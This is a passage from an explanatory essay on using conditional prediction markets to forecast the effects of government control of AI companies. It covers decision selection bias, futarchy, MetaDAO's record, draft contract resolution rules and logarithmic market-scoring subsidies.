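McCluskey blamed part of the problem on how traders had to place orders. Someone who believed that a Democrat would add $800 billion of debt had to multiply 80 by the election odds, bid the result, and change her bid whenever the odds moved. If she stopped watching, a better-informed trader could profit from her out-of-date offer. McCluskey thought Intrade could solve this by letting traders bid the implied value directly (80 in this example), but it would have had to change its software substantially.

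Traders and commenters added other explanations. One reader looked at the contracts online and could not tell that anyone was subsidising them. A trader who claimed to account for about a third of the volume said few people knew about the contracts or understood them. This trader was nearly sure Barack Obama would win, so was usually unwilling to push the non-Democratic contracts more than a point or two below McCain's price. The bet would be profitable if Obama won, but it did not bring the implied values to a realistic level. Another commenter suggested the market maker should adjust its own prices whenever the election odds changed. McCluskey wished he had thought of this, although it would have made his maximum loss harder to calculate.

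The subsidy might have made prices less accurate, since traders had to buy or sell 115 contracts to move a price by one step. For most of the last week of October, a software bug cut the market maker's liquidity by a factor of 115, which made prices much cheaper to move. They became more volatile, but McCluskey saw little sign that they became more accurate.

The subsidy did at least attract trades. A rival set of Intrade contracts on growth, unemployment and crime under individual candidates had no market maker, and hardly anyone traded them. During McCain's surge, their few prices implied a probability above 100% that his victory would bring strong growth, low unemployment and less crime.

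The oil contract was the most promising. It traded at almost exactly 50 in July, but McCluskey reported that it had shown some effect from May onwards, and that in September, when the race looked close, its price implied that an Obama victory would lower oil prices. He thought people should have taken this prediction seriously. The bond contract showed no effect.

By election day the result was no longer in much doubt, so the movement in oil prices revealed little. Oil rose over the contract's full period, mostly on Tuesday morning before there was much news of the result. It fell while the result was becoming certain, as the contract's traders had predicted in September. One small movement could easily be chance, and McCluskey wanted to repeat the design several times before trusting it. A contract of this kind can also show only the direction of an effect. A similar contract on a government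 takeover of an AI company would need a known date when traders would learn whether it would happen, such as the date of a close vote in Congress.

### The same division applied to AI

In the invented example, the control contract trades at 40 cents and the joint contract at 6, which implies a 15% risk of an accident if control happens. A 1-cent error in the joint price changes the implied risk by 2.5 percentage points. If the control contract traded at only 5 cents, the same error would change it by 20 percentage points. In the table, the true risk is always 15%.

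| Price of control | Correct joint price | Implied risk if the joint price is 1 cent too high |
|---|---|---|
| 40¢ | 6¢ | 17.5% |
| 20¢ | 3¢ | 20% |
| 10¢ | 1.5¢ | 25% |
| 5¢ | 0.75¢ | 35% |

Cheap contracts also tend to be overpriced. Buyers of the cheap Kalshi contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied lost more than 60% of their money. If the joint contract were equally overpriced, its price of 6 cents would mean a true probability below 2.4%, and the implied risk of an accident would be below 6% instead of 15%. The 40-cent contract on control would have no similar error to offset this one.

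The exchange can avoid the division by canceling bets if the condition fails, but traders then have little reason to take part when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a trader thinks the risk of an accident after a takeover is 25%, and the conditional price is 15 cents. She expects to gain 10 cents per contract if there is a takeover and nothing otherwise. With a 40% chance of a takeover, her expected gain is 4 cents. With a 5% chance, it is half a cent, less than the 1.7 cents or so that her 15 cents would earn by the end of 2029 in a savings account paying 3.5%.

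A legislator would also need to know the risk of a major accident without government control. If a contract on "no control and a major accident" cost 12 cents, the implied risk would be 12/60, or 20%, which is five points higher than the risk with control. But if both joint prices were wrong by 1 cent in opposite directions, the gap could be about one point or about nine, and even if the prices were exact, control might not be the cause of the gap.

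"Major AI accident" would need a definition too. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), by the economist Jason Abaluck, proposes that regulators act when AI systems forecast a high enough risk of disaster. Abaluck says a conditional forecast must specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place and the AI model's causal role. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people within about a year, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

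The last requirement would be the hardest for an exchange to judge. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, argue that a workable contract cannot depend on what AI "caused", because nobody can observe causation. Their argument is reasonable for gradual economic changes, but investigators can often establish the cause of a single accident. An exchange could settle the contract on the findings of an official inquiry, though the inquiry might finish after the deadline.

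### Conditional questions on AI policy today

Metaculus lets people write conditional pairs, in which forecasters predict the same outcome twice, once assuming a condition comes true and once assuming it does not. According to Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the site scores only the forecast whose assumption proves correct.

In one pair of forecasts, Metaculus users predicted when AI systems would become capable of developing AI software, with and without US restrictions on computing power before 2026. In June 2026, Metaculus showed July 2028 with restrictions and April 2027 without them, from 12 forecasters. Taken at face value, the forecasts associated restrictions with a 15-month delay. The United States did not impose the restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed them.

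Most conditional questions with more forecasters have AGI or a catastrophe as their condition, and few concern policy. The table draws on Metaculus' question lists from June and October 2026, its *Forecasting AI Futures* collection, and Will Aldred's (2024) question about military power.

| Condition | Outcome | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops AGI | The group responsible is part of a government project | 11% | 97 | October 2026 |
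| Five years have passed since AGI | An AI company is a military power | 6% | 59 | November 2025 |
| AI kills more than a million people before 2050 | The policy response is insufficient | 78% | 34 | October 2025 |
| An AI catastrophe occurs | It reduces the human population by at least 95% | 30% | 329 | June 2026 |

The creator of a Manifold question can make bets on it cancellable by promising to resolve it "N/A" if its condition fails. *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* includes a moratorium on AI among its answers and resolves N/A if humanity is extinct. Traders who expect extinction have no reason to bet on it in this market, so the prices don't measure how likely survival is.

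Conditional forecasts from workshops bear more directly on government action. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, brought together about 20 people, of whom an average of five or six answered each question. Participants thought meaningful US policy action before 2027 was unlikely, but more likely if an AI incident occurred first. In Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop, participants gave a 46% chance that, if a government-led project built the first AIR-10, the military or intelligence agencies would control the project.

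Real-money joint contracts are now common, but people use them mainly to gamble. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on pricing them, counted 11.4 million trades in 5.76 million joint markets on Kalshi in one week, or about two trades per market. *ParlayMarket* (2026) describes even single-event markets on public policy as often "woefully illiquid".

Sponsors can pay for more trading, as McCluskey did. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh want AI laboratories, technology companies and philanthropists to fund markets on the effects of AI, and note that Polymarket already lets sponsors reward people who post useful offers. They don't know how much money would make the prices informative. McCluskey risked $42,000 in 2008 and could not keep two of his six contracts below their maximum value.

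## Whether a conditional price shows what a policy would do

Thin trading spoiled most of the 2008 contracts, but a conditional price can mislead even in a busy market with well-informed traders. Suppose prices in such a market imply a 24% risk of an AI disaster if the US government takes control of an AI company and an 8% risk if it doesn't. Both figures could be right even if government control makes a disaster less likely, because governments may take control mostly when a disaster already looks likely.

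### Hanson's proposal

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that organisations use conditional markets to advise on decisions. He calls the idea futarchy when it applies to government. As Manifold's newsletter explains in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, voters and their representatives would still choose the country's goals and decide how to measure success. Traders would bet on that measure under each proposed policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the best price. The exchange would cancel all bets on the rejected policies.

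The case for futarchy is that traders lose money if they misjudge a policy, whereas most of the officials, executives and campaigners who argue about it lose nothing.

### Why the prices can point the wrong way

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight imagines a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. Traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and would wreck Tesla to hurt him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true. Traders therefore expect a low share price if Musk is fired, even though firing him would by itself raise it.

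A conditional market estimates P(disaster | control), the chance of a disaster in the cases where the government takes control. A legislator needs P(disaster | do(control)), the chance of a disaster if the government imposes control regardless of the circumstances. The two differ whenever something else, such as a crisis, affects both the decision and the outcome. The blogger Anders_H made this general argument in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, and Hanson had discussed a version of it since 1999 under the name decision selection bias.

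An invented example shows how large the error can be. There is a 30% chance of a crisis, perhaps a war or a series of AI accidents. The government has an 80% chance of taking control in a crisis and a 10% chance in calm times. In a crisis, the risk of disaster is 30% if the government takes control and 40% if it does not. In calm times, it is 4% with control and 5% without. The table applies these probabilities to 10,000 possible futures.

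| | Futures with control | Disasters | Futures without control | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 2,400 | 720 (30%) | 600 | 240 (40%) |
| Calm | 700 | 28 (4%) | 6,300 | 315 (5%) |
| All | 3,100 | 748 (24%) | 6,900 | 555 (8%) |

Control lowers the risk in both rows, yet the market price is 24% with control and 8% without, because 77% of the futures with control contain a crisis, compared with 9% of the others. The risk would be 11.8% if the government took control in every future and 15.5% if it never did. Control therefore lowers the risk by almost 4 percentage points, although the prices seem to show that it raises the risk by 16.

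Traders who understand this bias can't correct it. Someone who sold the contract on disaster given control at 12 cents, because she knew the true effect of control, would lose an average of 12 cents each time the bet counted. The bias could also make control look safer than it is, if the government took over only the laboratories with the best security.

### Letting the market decide

Hanson accepts that the bias exists but considers it avoidable. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that the prices lack. If the market price determines the decision, no official can act on private information.

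Dynomight replies with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the higher market price gets flipped, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Bets on the other coin are void and refunded. A trader should pay more for B even though A is more likely to land heads. If other people discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back, so her bet mostly stands only when B lands heads.

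The Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this market, with an announcement about coin B due 24 hours before the close. Traders quickly bid B up to about 90%. Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only if new information appears after traders set a price and before someone decides. After the announcement, the price was right.

Dynomight then changed the timing. Each day, the market has a 1-in-30 chance of closing and a 1-in-30 chance of revealing whether coin B always lands heads. Half the time, the market closes before the reveal, and a bet on B pays off with a probability of 59%. The other half of the time, the reveal comes first, and bets on B count only if it always lands heads. A fair price for B is then 0.59/0.795, or 74 cents, and it stays there until the day of the decision. If there has been no reveal by then, the market flips B, the worse coin. Hanson agreed that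 such prices are badly biased, and would hold a separate market before each possible decision date, with "wait" as one of the options.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and argues that traders can create the bias even when no relevant information is hidden from them. Suppose a futarchy is considering a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that only a prosperous country would approve such a waste, they will expect high welfare if the bull is approved, and their bids will cause it to be approved. A rescue package has the opposite problem, because approving it suggests that a crisis is near. A government takeover of an AI company looks much more like the rescue package, so a futarchy might reject a takeover that would help.

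Approval reveals something only if traders still have private information when the market closes, which weakens this argument. The post accepts that the bias shrinks as traders become better informed. Its main field evidence comes from Ford, which ran conditional markets on whether proposed car features would interest customers if Ford tested them. Features with falling prices never reached the target, yet traders kept paying for them, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would test only promising ideas. However, Ford had listed features it never showed to customers, and may have cancelled those markets, so the results are inconclusive.

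One of Dynomight's readers offered a useful compromise, using the example of a market on cancer treatments. One option is amputating the left leg, which is the best choice only if rare test results come back. While amputation is unlikely to be chosen, traders can safely pay a high price for it, because their bets will count only if those results lead to it. But if their own bids were about to cause the amputation, they would sell. The price of a leading option may therefore be reliable when the price of an unlikely one is not, and nationalisation is unlikely in calm times.

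### Trading until the decision

Hanson's usual remedy is to announce the decision shortly before making it and let people trade until then. In the invented example, suppose everyone learns on Monday whether there is a crisis and the government decides on Tuesday. Monday night's prices would then show the true effect of control. They would be 30% with control and 40% without it if there is a crisis, and 4% and 5% if there isn't.

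A takeover rarely comes with such a timetable. Parliament took only a day to give ministers the power to direct British Steel, and a government planning a surprise takeover would hide the date. Hanson's version with repeated markets could offer the options "take control this month" and "wait" every month until 2030. That would split a small amount of trading across dozens of markets, and even Kalshi's single contract on government control had hardly traded by June 2026.

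### Separate prices for a crisis

An exchange could also make prices conditional on the crisis itself, with one pair that counts only if a crisis occurs and another that counts only if it doesn't. The first pair would again be 30% and 40% and the second 4% and 5%, and nobody would need to know when the government will decide.

This works only if the definition of a crisis captures everything that affects both the decision and the risk. Suppose a third of crises are severe, with a disaster risk of 50% with control and 60% without. The rest are mild, with risks of 20% and 30%. The averages are still 30% and 40%, and control still lowers the risk by 10 points in every crisis. But if the government always takes control in severe crises and does so in 70% of mild ones, the market shows a risk of 32.5% with control and 30% without, which again makes control look harmful when it helps.

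The crisis must also come before the decision. Otherwise, control could prevent some crises, and a comparison limited to crises would miss that benefit. Limiting the comparison to crises would also mean that bets count less often, since a crisis without control happens in only 6% of futures.

### Officials who trade

If officials can see how severe a crisis is and traders can't, Hanson would let the officials trade or have them publish what they know. An official who knows a crisis has begun could buy the contract on disaster without government control for 8 cents when it is worth 40, and her purchases would push the price towards 40 cents.

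Such trading is illegal and could reveal a secret, and it would also give her a bad incentive. Her bets count only if the government does not take control, so once she had bought the contracts, she would profit by arguing against government control, even though it lowers the risk.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem affects traders with no interest in the policy itself. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever the market rates more likely to make a profit. The prices are 67% for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader knows that solar's true chance is 33% and that wind's price is correct.

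If she corrects only the solar price, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar bets and pays her nothing, because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar and rewards her for correcting the solar price. She loses no money by lying about wind, because the wind bets are now void. The company gets a 33% chance of a profit instead of the 40% chance it would have had with wind.

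Other traders could undo the lie if they had time, so this trick works best near the market's close. That is awkward for Hanson, who wants to use the prices just before a decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with such markets as a hard problem in general.

### Deciding at random

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market gives every trader a reason to be honest only if each option has some chance of being chosen and the organiser divides each trader's score by the probability that the chosen option had of being picked. They compare the organiser to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect a question that never gets marked, so every question needs some chance of being marked, and one that is rarely marked must count for more when it is.

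The same weights would remove the bias from the invented example if the government decided by lottery, with announced odds of taking control of 80% in a crisis and 10% in calm times. A bet on control would count 1.25 times in a crisis (1/0.8) and 10 times in calm times (1/0.1). The 720 disasters in a crisis would then count as 900 and the 28 in calm times as 280, out of a weighted total of 10,000 futures. The price would be 11.8%, which is the true risk with control. But real governments don't announce odds. If the 80% only describes how often politicians would act in a crisis, and they act in the worst ones, the weights do not help.

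The table shows what the prices would be if a coin toss sometimes replaced the government's judgement and all bets counted equally. Using the coin toss only occasionally barely helps the prices show what the policy would do.

| Decisions made by coin toss | Price with control | Price without control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| 80% | 13.5% | 13.6% |
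| All | 11.8% | 15.5% |

The government would have to toss a coin for about four decisions in five before the prices even came out in the right order.

*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes a cheaper scheme, which Dynomight had also suggested in 2022. The organiser cancels the bets in 99.9% of markets and is free to use those markets' prices. In the other 0.1%, the decision is made at random and the bets count. Traders therefore have to forecast the effect of control imposed at random, so the prices should be 11.8% and 15.5%. To keep traders interested, a sponsor who would normally offer a $10,000 subsidy instead offers $10 million, payable only if the bets count. An insurer could cover that for slightly more than $10,000.

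Critics worry that someone could buy influence cheaply, because large bets would almost never be settled. *Futarchy is parasitic* considers a firm that wants a government contract, in a market where 1% of bets count and officials otherwise follow the price 80% of the time. The firm could bet about 158 times the contract's value to prop up its own price and still expect to break even. One correct reply is that traders who bet against the firm gain, on average, as much as it loses. But they would have to match its bets and tie up the money. An AI company trying to avoid a takeover could have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

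For nationalisation, the more basic obstacle is that no government would seize a company because of a coin toss, or could easily defend doing so in court. Hanson's milder suggestion is to reject about 5% of accepted changes at random, though officials would then have to accept a rejection even when they feared an imminent disaster. In the example, this would block 155 of the 3,100 takeovers, and 32% of those futures would end in disaster, compared with 24% when the takeover went ahead. That comparison correctly shows that control reduces the risk by 8 points in the situations where the government wants it. But as one of Hanson's readers noticed, the bets would have to be conditional on a random rejection specifically. If the market combined the 155 blocked takeovers with all the other futures without control, the price of disaster without control would rise only from 8.0% to 8.6%.

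Smaller measures would be easier to randomise. An agency that planned to put resident inspectors in every AI laboratory could draw lots to decide which laboratories got them first, and traders could bet on the difference in reported incidents between those laboratories and the ones still waiting.

### What happened at MetaDAO

MetaDAO, an online organisation on the Solana blockchain, has used conditional markets for real decisions since November 2023. Its members own a token called META, and it aims to raise the token's price. For each proposal, it opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market in META. According to Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, traders deposit money and receive a matching amount to use in each market. When the decision is made, only trades in the market matching the result stand.

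Trading normally lasts three days. The proposal passes if the pass market's average price over those days is at least 3% above the fail market's, according to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*. Averaging makes it harder to change the outcome by moving prices at the last minute, but it gives the first day's prices as much weight as the last day's. That conflicts with Hanson's advice to use prices from just before the decision, when traders know the most.

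The best-known decisions include at least four rejections and two approvals, one of them at a spin-off. They are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate a pass rate.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Sell tokens to the investment firm Pantera Capital (February 2024) | Rejected |
| Sell $50,000 of tokens to the trader Ben Hawkins below the market price | Rejected |
| Build a product called Futard.io | Rejected |
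| Sell $6 million of tokens to two venture capital firms at a 30–40% discount | Rejected |
| Destroy some tokens, against the team's wishes | Passed |
| Close the spin-off mtnCapital and refund its investors | Passed |

Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* reports the approvals, which suggest that traders can overrule the people in charge. The rejection of the $6 million sale suggests the same. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* says the team wanted that sale so it could hire staff and keep operating for longer. But nobody can tell whether the rejected deals would have raised the token's price, so the record doesn't show that the decisions were good.

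Hawkins tried to manipulate the decision on his own proposal. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* reports that he spent $250,000, largely on bids in the pass market that valued MetaDAO at twice its current price. Other traders sold to him, and the proposal failed. It is encouraging that he lost despite committing five times the value of the deal. However, his purchases in the pass market were void once the proposal failed, so the attempt probably cost him much less than $250,000. MetaDAO was also tiny. CoinDesk (2024) reported a sale of 4,000 tokens for $2.2 million, which implies that the whole organisation was worth about $12 million.

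People still make some of the decisions in organizations governed by markets. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes how MetaDAO appointed "benevolent dictators" to act faster than its markets could. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists ways a proposer could raise the pass price without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers must screen proposals.

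MetaDAO also has an easier question to answer than a legislature would. The token's price is available every second and depends heavily on traders' confidence, so a decision that only signals confidence may still raise the price. A market on AI disasters would take years to resolve, and traders' confidence would not prevent a disaster.

### When officials act on the price

Most governments would keep the decision and treat a price as advice, but traders would then have to predict how officials will react to it. Suppose officials watch an ordinary contract that pays $1 if an AI disaster happens, and plan to take control if its price rises above 35 cents. In a crisis, the risk of disaster is 40% if they don't take control and 30% if they do. At a price of 40 cents, officials would take control, and the contract would be worth only 30 cents. At 30 cents, they would do nothing and it would be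 worth 40 cents, so neither price can last. The price could settle at 35 cents only if traders thought officials were as likely to take control as not at that price.

Economists found this problem in other markets. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford warned central banks in 1997 against setting interest rates by reacting to private forecasts of inflation. If forecasters trusted the bank to hit its target, they would always forecast the target, and the bank would learn nothing about when to act. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott studied regulators who use share prices to decide whether to rescue a bank. A middling price could mean a fairly healthy bank, or a failing one that traders expect the regulator to save. The price is useful only to a regulator with enough information of its own to tell these cases apart.

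The same confusion would arise with AI. A market could show a 30% risk of disaster in a mild crisis where traders expect officials to do nothing, or in a worse one where they expect a government takeover. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* gives President Trump's tariffs as a real example. It guesses that share prices fell only about a tenth as far as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to last, because traders thought falling prices would make him back down.

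Prices can also change what other people do. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a widely watched price helps people coordinate, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. It examined three political shocks during the 2024 US election and found that only the assassination attempt on Trump met its conditions for a strong effect. A widely watched contract on government control of an AI company could lead investors to sell or researchers to leave before officials decided anything, but Kalshi's contract is too obscure to do that.

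Conditional contracts avoid part of the problem. In a crisis, the risk without government control is 40% whatever officials plan to do, so the price should not fall when a takeover becomes likely. But if officials always took control when that price passed 35 cents, every bet at 40 cents would be cancelled, and traders would have no reason to keep the price accurate. The price would stay informative only if officials sometimes didn't take control after it passed 35 cents.

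## A set of contracts for government control of AI companies, worked through

Conditional prices are hard to interpret even when the condition is clearly defined, and government control of an AI company has no agreed definition. A set of narrow contracts could avoid the word "nationalised" and price each kind of control separately. The contracts below are illustrative. No exchange lists them, and their prices are invented.

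*Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, advice from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, shows how a question's answer can depend on the meaning of one word. Its example is a question on whether Waymo, a driverless taxi company, will "expand" to London. Waymo might announce the plan, get permission to test its cars and carry its first paying customer months apart, and any of these steps could count as expanding. A takeover of OpenAI would also have stages. A president might announce it in March, Congress might pass a law in June, and officials might give their first instruction in September, if at all.

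### Seven contracts for each company

Each contract names one company and pays $1 if the event happens before 1 January 2030.

| Contract | What has to happen | Closest earlier case | Invented price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stake | The government owns at least 1% | Intel, 2025 | 40¢ |
| Large stake | The government owns at least 25% | Citigroup, 2009 | 8¢ |
| Majority | The government holds over 50% of the votes | General Motors, 2009 | 4¢ |
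| Director | Federal officials choose at least one voting director | General Motors, 2009 | 10¢ |
| Order | Officials issue a binding order to supply or hand over a model | The order the Pentagon threatened in 2026 | 15¢ |
| Block | A law lets officials forbid the release of a finished model | U.S. Steel's golden share, 2025 | 20¢ |
| Direction | Officials run the company's daily business | US railways, 1917 | 6¢ |

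These prices imply a 40% chance that the government takes a stake in the company and a 6% chance that officials run it. Stakes between 1% and 25% account for 32 of the 40 percentage points. The government gaining a power to block releases is more than three times as likely as officials running the company. A single contract on nationalisation would not distinguish between these outcomes.

These contracts also distinguish between having a power and using it, unlike Kalshi's sentence on operational control. The block contract pays as soon as the law takes effect, even if officials never stop a release, while the direction contract pays only if officials give instructions.

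The stake contracts must account for different share classes. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it sold 1.127 billion Class A shares in its November listing. If a company's share classes carry different voting rights, 25% of its shares may carry more or less than 25% of its votes. The two lower thresholds therefore use the share of stock or votes, whichever percentage is larger, and the majority contract uses votes alone. Google DeepMind needs a separate rule because the government would normally have to buy shares in its parent company, Alphabet.

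Because the events overlap, adding the seven prices would overstate the probability of "some government control". The probability that at least one event happens is between 40%, the highest single price, and 91%, the sum of all the prices except those for the larger stakes, which the small stake already covers. The set also splits a small pool of traders across seven contracts for each company.

### One contract in full

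The direction contract is the hardest of the seven to write. A usable version might read as follows.

**US officials direct OpenAI before 2030**

1. **Event.** The contract pays $1 if federal officials give OpenAI's managers at least three binding instructions within 90 days. The instructions must cover at least two of these subjects: which models to train, when to release them, who may use them, who holds senior posts, and how to spend money or computing power. The first instruction must come before 1 January 2030.
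2. **Binding instructions.** An instruction is binding if a law, an order or an agreement obliges the managers to follow it. A customer's instructions about its own purchase do not count. Neither do rules that apply to the whole industry.
3. **Officials.** These include members of the armed forces and anyone a federal agency appoints to manage the company. Courts and state governments do not count.
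4. **Successors.** "OpenAI" includes its non-profit and for-profit arms and any organisation that takes on most of its research staff. If OpenAI becomes part of a larger company, only instructions about AI work count.
5. **Unfinished deals.** An announcement, a bill, a signed agreement or an unused power does not count.
6. **Reversal.** The contract still pays if the officials later leave or a court later rules that they acted unlawfully. An instruction does not count if a court suspends it before the managers have to obey.
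7. **Sources.** The exchange relies first on laws, published orders, court records, company filings and reports by federal auditors. If these do not settle the matter, it relies on two news organisations from a list of five, each with its own evidence.
8. **Dates.** Trading ends on 31 December 2029. The exchange accepts evidence that appears by 30 June 2030.
9. **Unclear cases.** A panel of five people decides, and the exchange names them before trading starts.

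The figure of three instructions in 90 days is based on British Steel, where ministers issued 17 instructions in under ten months, or about five every 90 days. A rule requiring daily instructions would have excluded British Steel, the clearest recent case of a government running a company it did not own.

The successor clause mentions staff but not models because a spy agency that stole a copy of OpenAI's best model would otherwise count as OpenAI's successor. Since officials direct the agency, the contract would then pay out as if the government had taken over the company. The contract would rightly pay if most of OpenAI's researchers moved to a national laboratory.

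Polymarket Guide's *Understanding Resolution Criteria* lists three kinds of evidence that contracts use: posts from official social media accounts, public statements, and a consensus of credible reporting. The draft gives documents priority over all three because officials sometimes overstate what they have done, as Hegseth did in his post about Anthropic.

Clause 5 is stricter than Kalshi's template for shareholdings, which pays out when a stake is announced. An exchange could list both versions of the stake contracts. Dividing the price for a completed stake by the price for an announced one would then give the chance that an announced deal closes.

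The draft still has gaps. A single order to stop all training would cripple OpenAI, but it is one instruction on one subject, so it would not trigger the direction contract or any of the other six. The direction contract would also resolve No if managers did whatever officials suggested without any legal duty to do so. An eighth contract could cover the order to stop. Informal obedience is much harder to define, and a panel is probably the only way to judge it.

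### Settling the unclear cases

An exchange can treat a borderline event as a No, refund the traders, pay part of the dollar or ask a panel. This rule affects the price even if traders' forecasts of what the government will do stay the same. The trader from earlier sections saw a 15% chance of a clear takeover, a 35% chance of a borderline event and a 50% chance of neither. The table shows the most she should pay for a Yes contract under each rule.

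| Treatment of borderline events | Most she should pay | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count as No | 15¢ | None |
| Refund | 23¢ | She gets back what she paid |
| Partial payment | 33¢ | Borderline events score 50 out of 100 on average |
| Panel | 36¢ | The panel says Yes to 60% of them |

Counting unclear cases as No is simple and predictable. This rule suits the stake contracts, where few cases will be unclear. But for direction by officials, it would leave out the gradual, half-formal control that Cheng and Katzke expected.

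A refund is fair to traders who could not have known how the exchange would read the rule, but it discards the forecast when the event is most interesting. Refunds are also awkward to carry out because contracts change hands many times at different prices. Exchanges therefore tend to settle at the last price, which gives someone with a large position a reason to move that price just before trading stops.

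A contract that pays out partially needs a scoring scale. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) recommends a method from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which combines several overlapping questions into an index of a vague concept. An index of government control could pay a seventh of a dollar for each of the seven events that happens. Its fair price would be the average of the seven prices, or 14.7 cents. That price could mean that one minor event is almost certain, or that there is a 15% chance of all seven happening together, so readers would learn more from the separate prices. An exchange doesn't need to list the index, because readers can work out the average themselves.

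Writers of AI forecasting questions call this kind of panel a "resolution council". Its members agree in advance to investigate and give their best judgement when no published source can settle a question. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, commissioned a long list of AI questions, many of which rely on a resolution council. For example, the council would decide whether a US regulation was designed to slow AI progress, and how much the Chinese government had spent on training models. An earlier volunteer council of AI researchers considered drawing the judges for each decision at random from a larger group.

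A council can answer questions that a checklist doesn't cover, but traders then have to forecast its members' opinions as well as the event. The members should therefore publish their reasons, and banning them from trading would avoid the conflicts of interest found in Polymarket's token votes. Choosing members at random would make them harder to lobby or bribe, since nobody would know in advance whom to approach.

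An exchange could also check its checklist for gaps by adding one contract per company that pays if the council decides, using its ordinary understanding of control, that the government controlled the company before 2030. If that contract traded at 20 cents while the direction contract traded at 6 and the majority ownership contract at 4, traders would be expecting a kind of control that the narrow contracts don't cover.

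### Secret control

If a contract needs public proof, the price of Yes should be the chance that officials take control and that the proof appears in time. This is P(control) × P(known | control), where P(known | control) is the chance that a takeover becomes public before the evidence date.

Suppose there is a 6% chance of an open takeover of OpenAI before 2030 and a 4% chance of a secret one. The secret takeover is equally likely to start at any time from 2027 to 2029, and each year journalists have a 20% chance of exposing it. The true chance of a takeover is then 10%, but the price depends on how long the exchange accepts evidence. The last column shows how high the price of Yes could stay even if every trader thought a takeover impossible, because buying No ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. It assumes a trader who buys No at the end of 2026, earns no interest on it and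 could get 3.5% a year elsewhere.

| Evidence accepted until | Share of secret takeovers that pay | Correct price of Yes | Possible price of an impossible event |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 27% | 7.1¢ | 10¢ |
| June 2030 | 35% | 7.4¢ | 11¢ |
| End of 2031 | 53% | 8.1¢ | 16¢ |
| End of 2034 | 76% | 9.0¢ | 24¢ |

Accepting evidence for five more years would bring the correct price two cents closer to the truth, but it could add 14 cents of error on an exchange that pays no interest. The draft contract compromises on six months, which gives reporters time to follow up a takeover in the last weeks of 2029 but is too short to catch most secret takeovers.

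Late disclosure would not change the payout, but a separate contract could pay $1 if evidence appears between July 2030 and the end of 2034 that officials secretly met the test before 2030. On the same assumptions, this contract would be worth about 1.7 cents, in the range where prices are least reliable. A council would not help much either, because a member with a security clearance might know about a secret takeover but could not lawfully reveal it by voting Yes.

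Polls can cover questions that nobody will ever settle. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. If forecasters expect the others to think carefully and answer honestly, they can best match them by doing the same. However, the method does not reward someone for revealing a secret that the others cannot guess, and people who know such secrets would be the most useful forecasters in a poll on secret government control.

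### What a sponsor would pay

Few professional traders would keep offers open in 28 obscure markets, seven for each of four companies. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, make this point about niche events in general and describe the usual remedy. A sponsor funds an automated market maker and expects to lose money to better-informed traders as payment for their information.

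The standard design is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Gnosis' *LMSR Primer*, the documentation for a software toolkit, gives the formula

C = b ln(sum of exp(q_i/b)).

Here q_i is the number of contracts the market maker has sold on outcome i, minus any it has bought back, and b sets how much money it takes to move the price. A trader pays C after her trade minus C before it. The current price of outcome i is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of exp(q_j/b) over all outcomes j.

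Take a Yes/No market with b = $10,000. The price of Yes is 40% if, for example, traders have bought 4,055 No contracts and no Yes contracts. C is then $9,163. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% buys 4,055 Yes contracts, which makes the two quantities equal and raises the price to 50%. C rises to $10,986, so she pays $1,823, or about 45 cents a contract. She makes about $2,230 if the event happens and loses the $1,823 if it doesn't. If she is right that the chance is 50%, her expected profit is $204.

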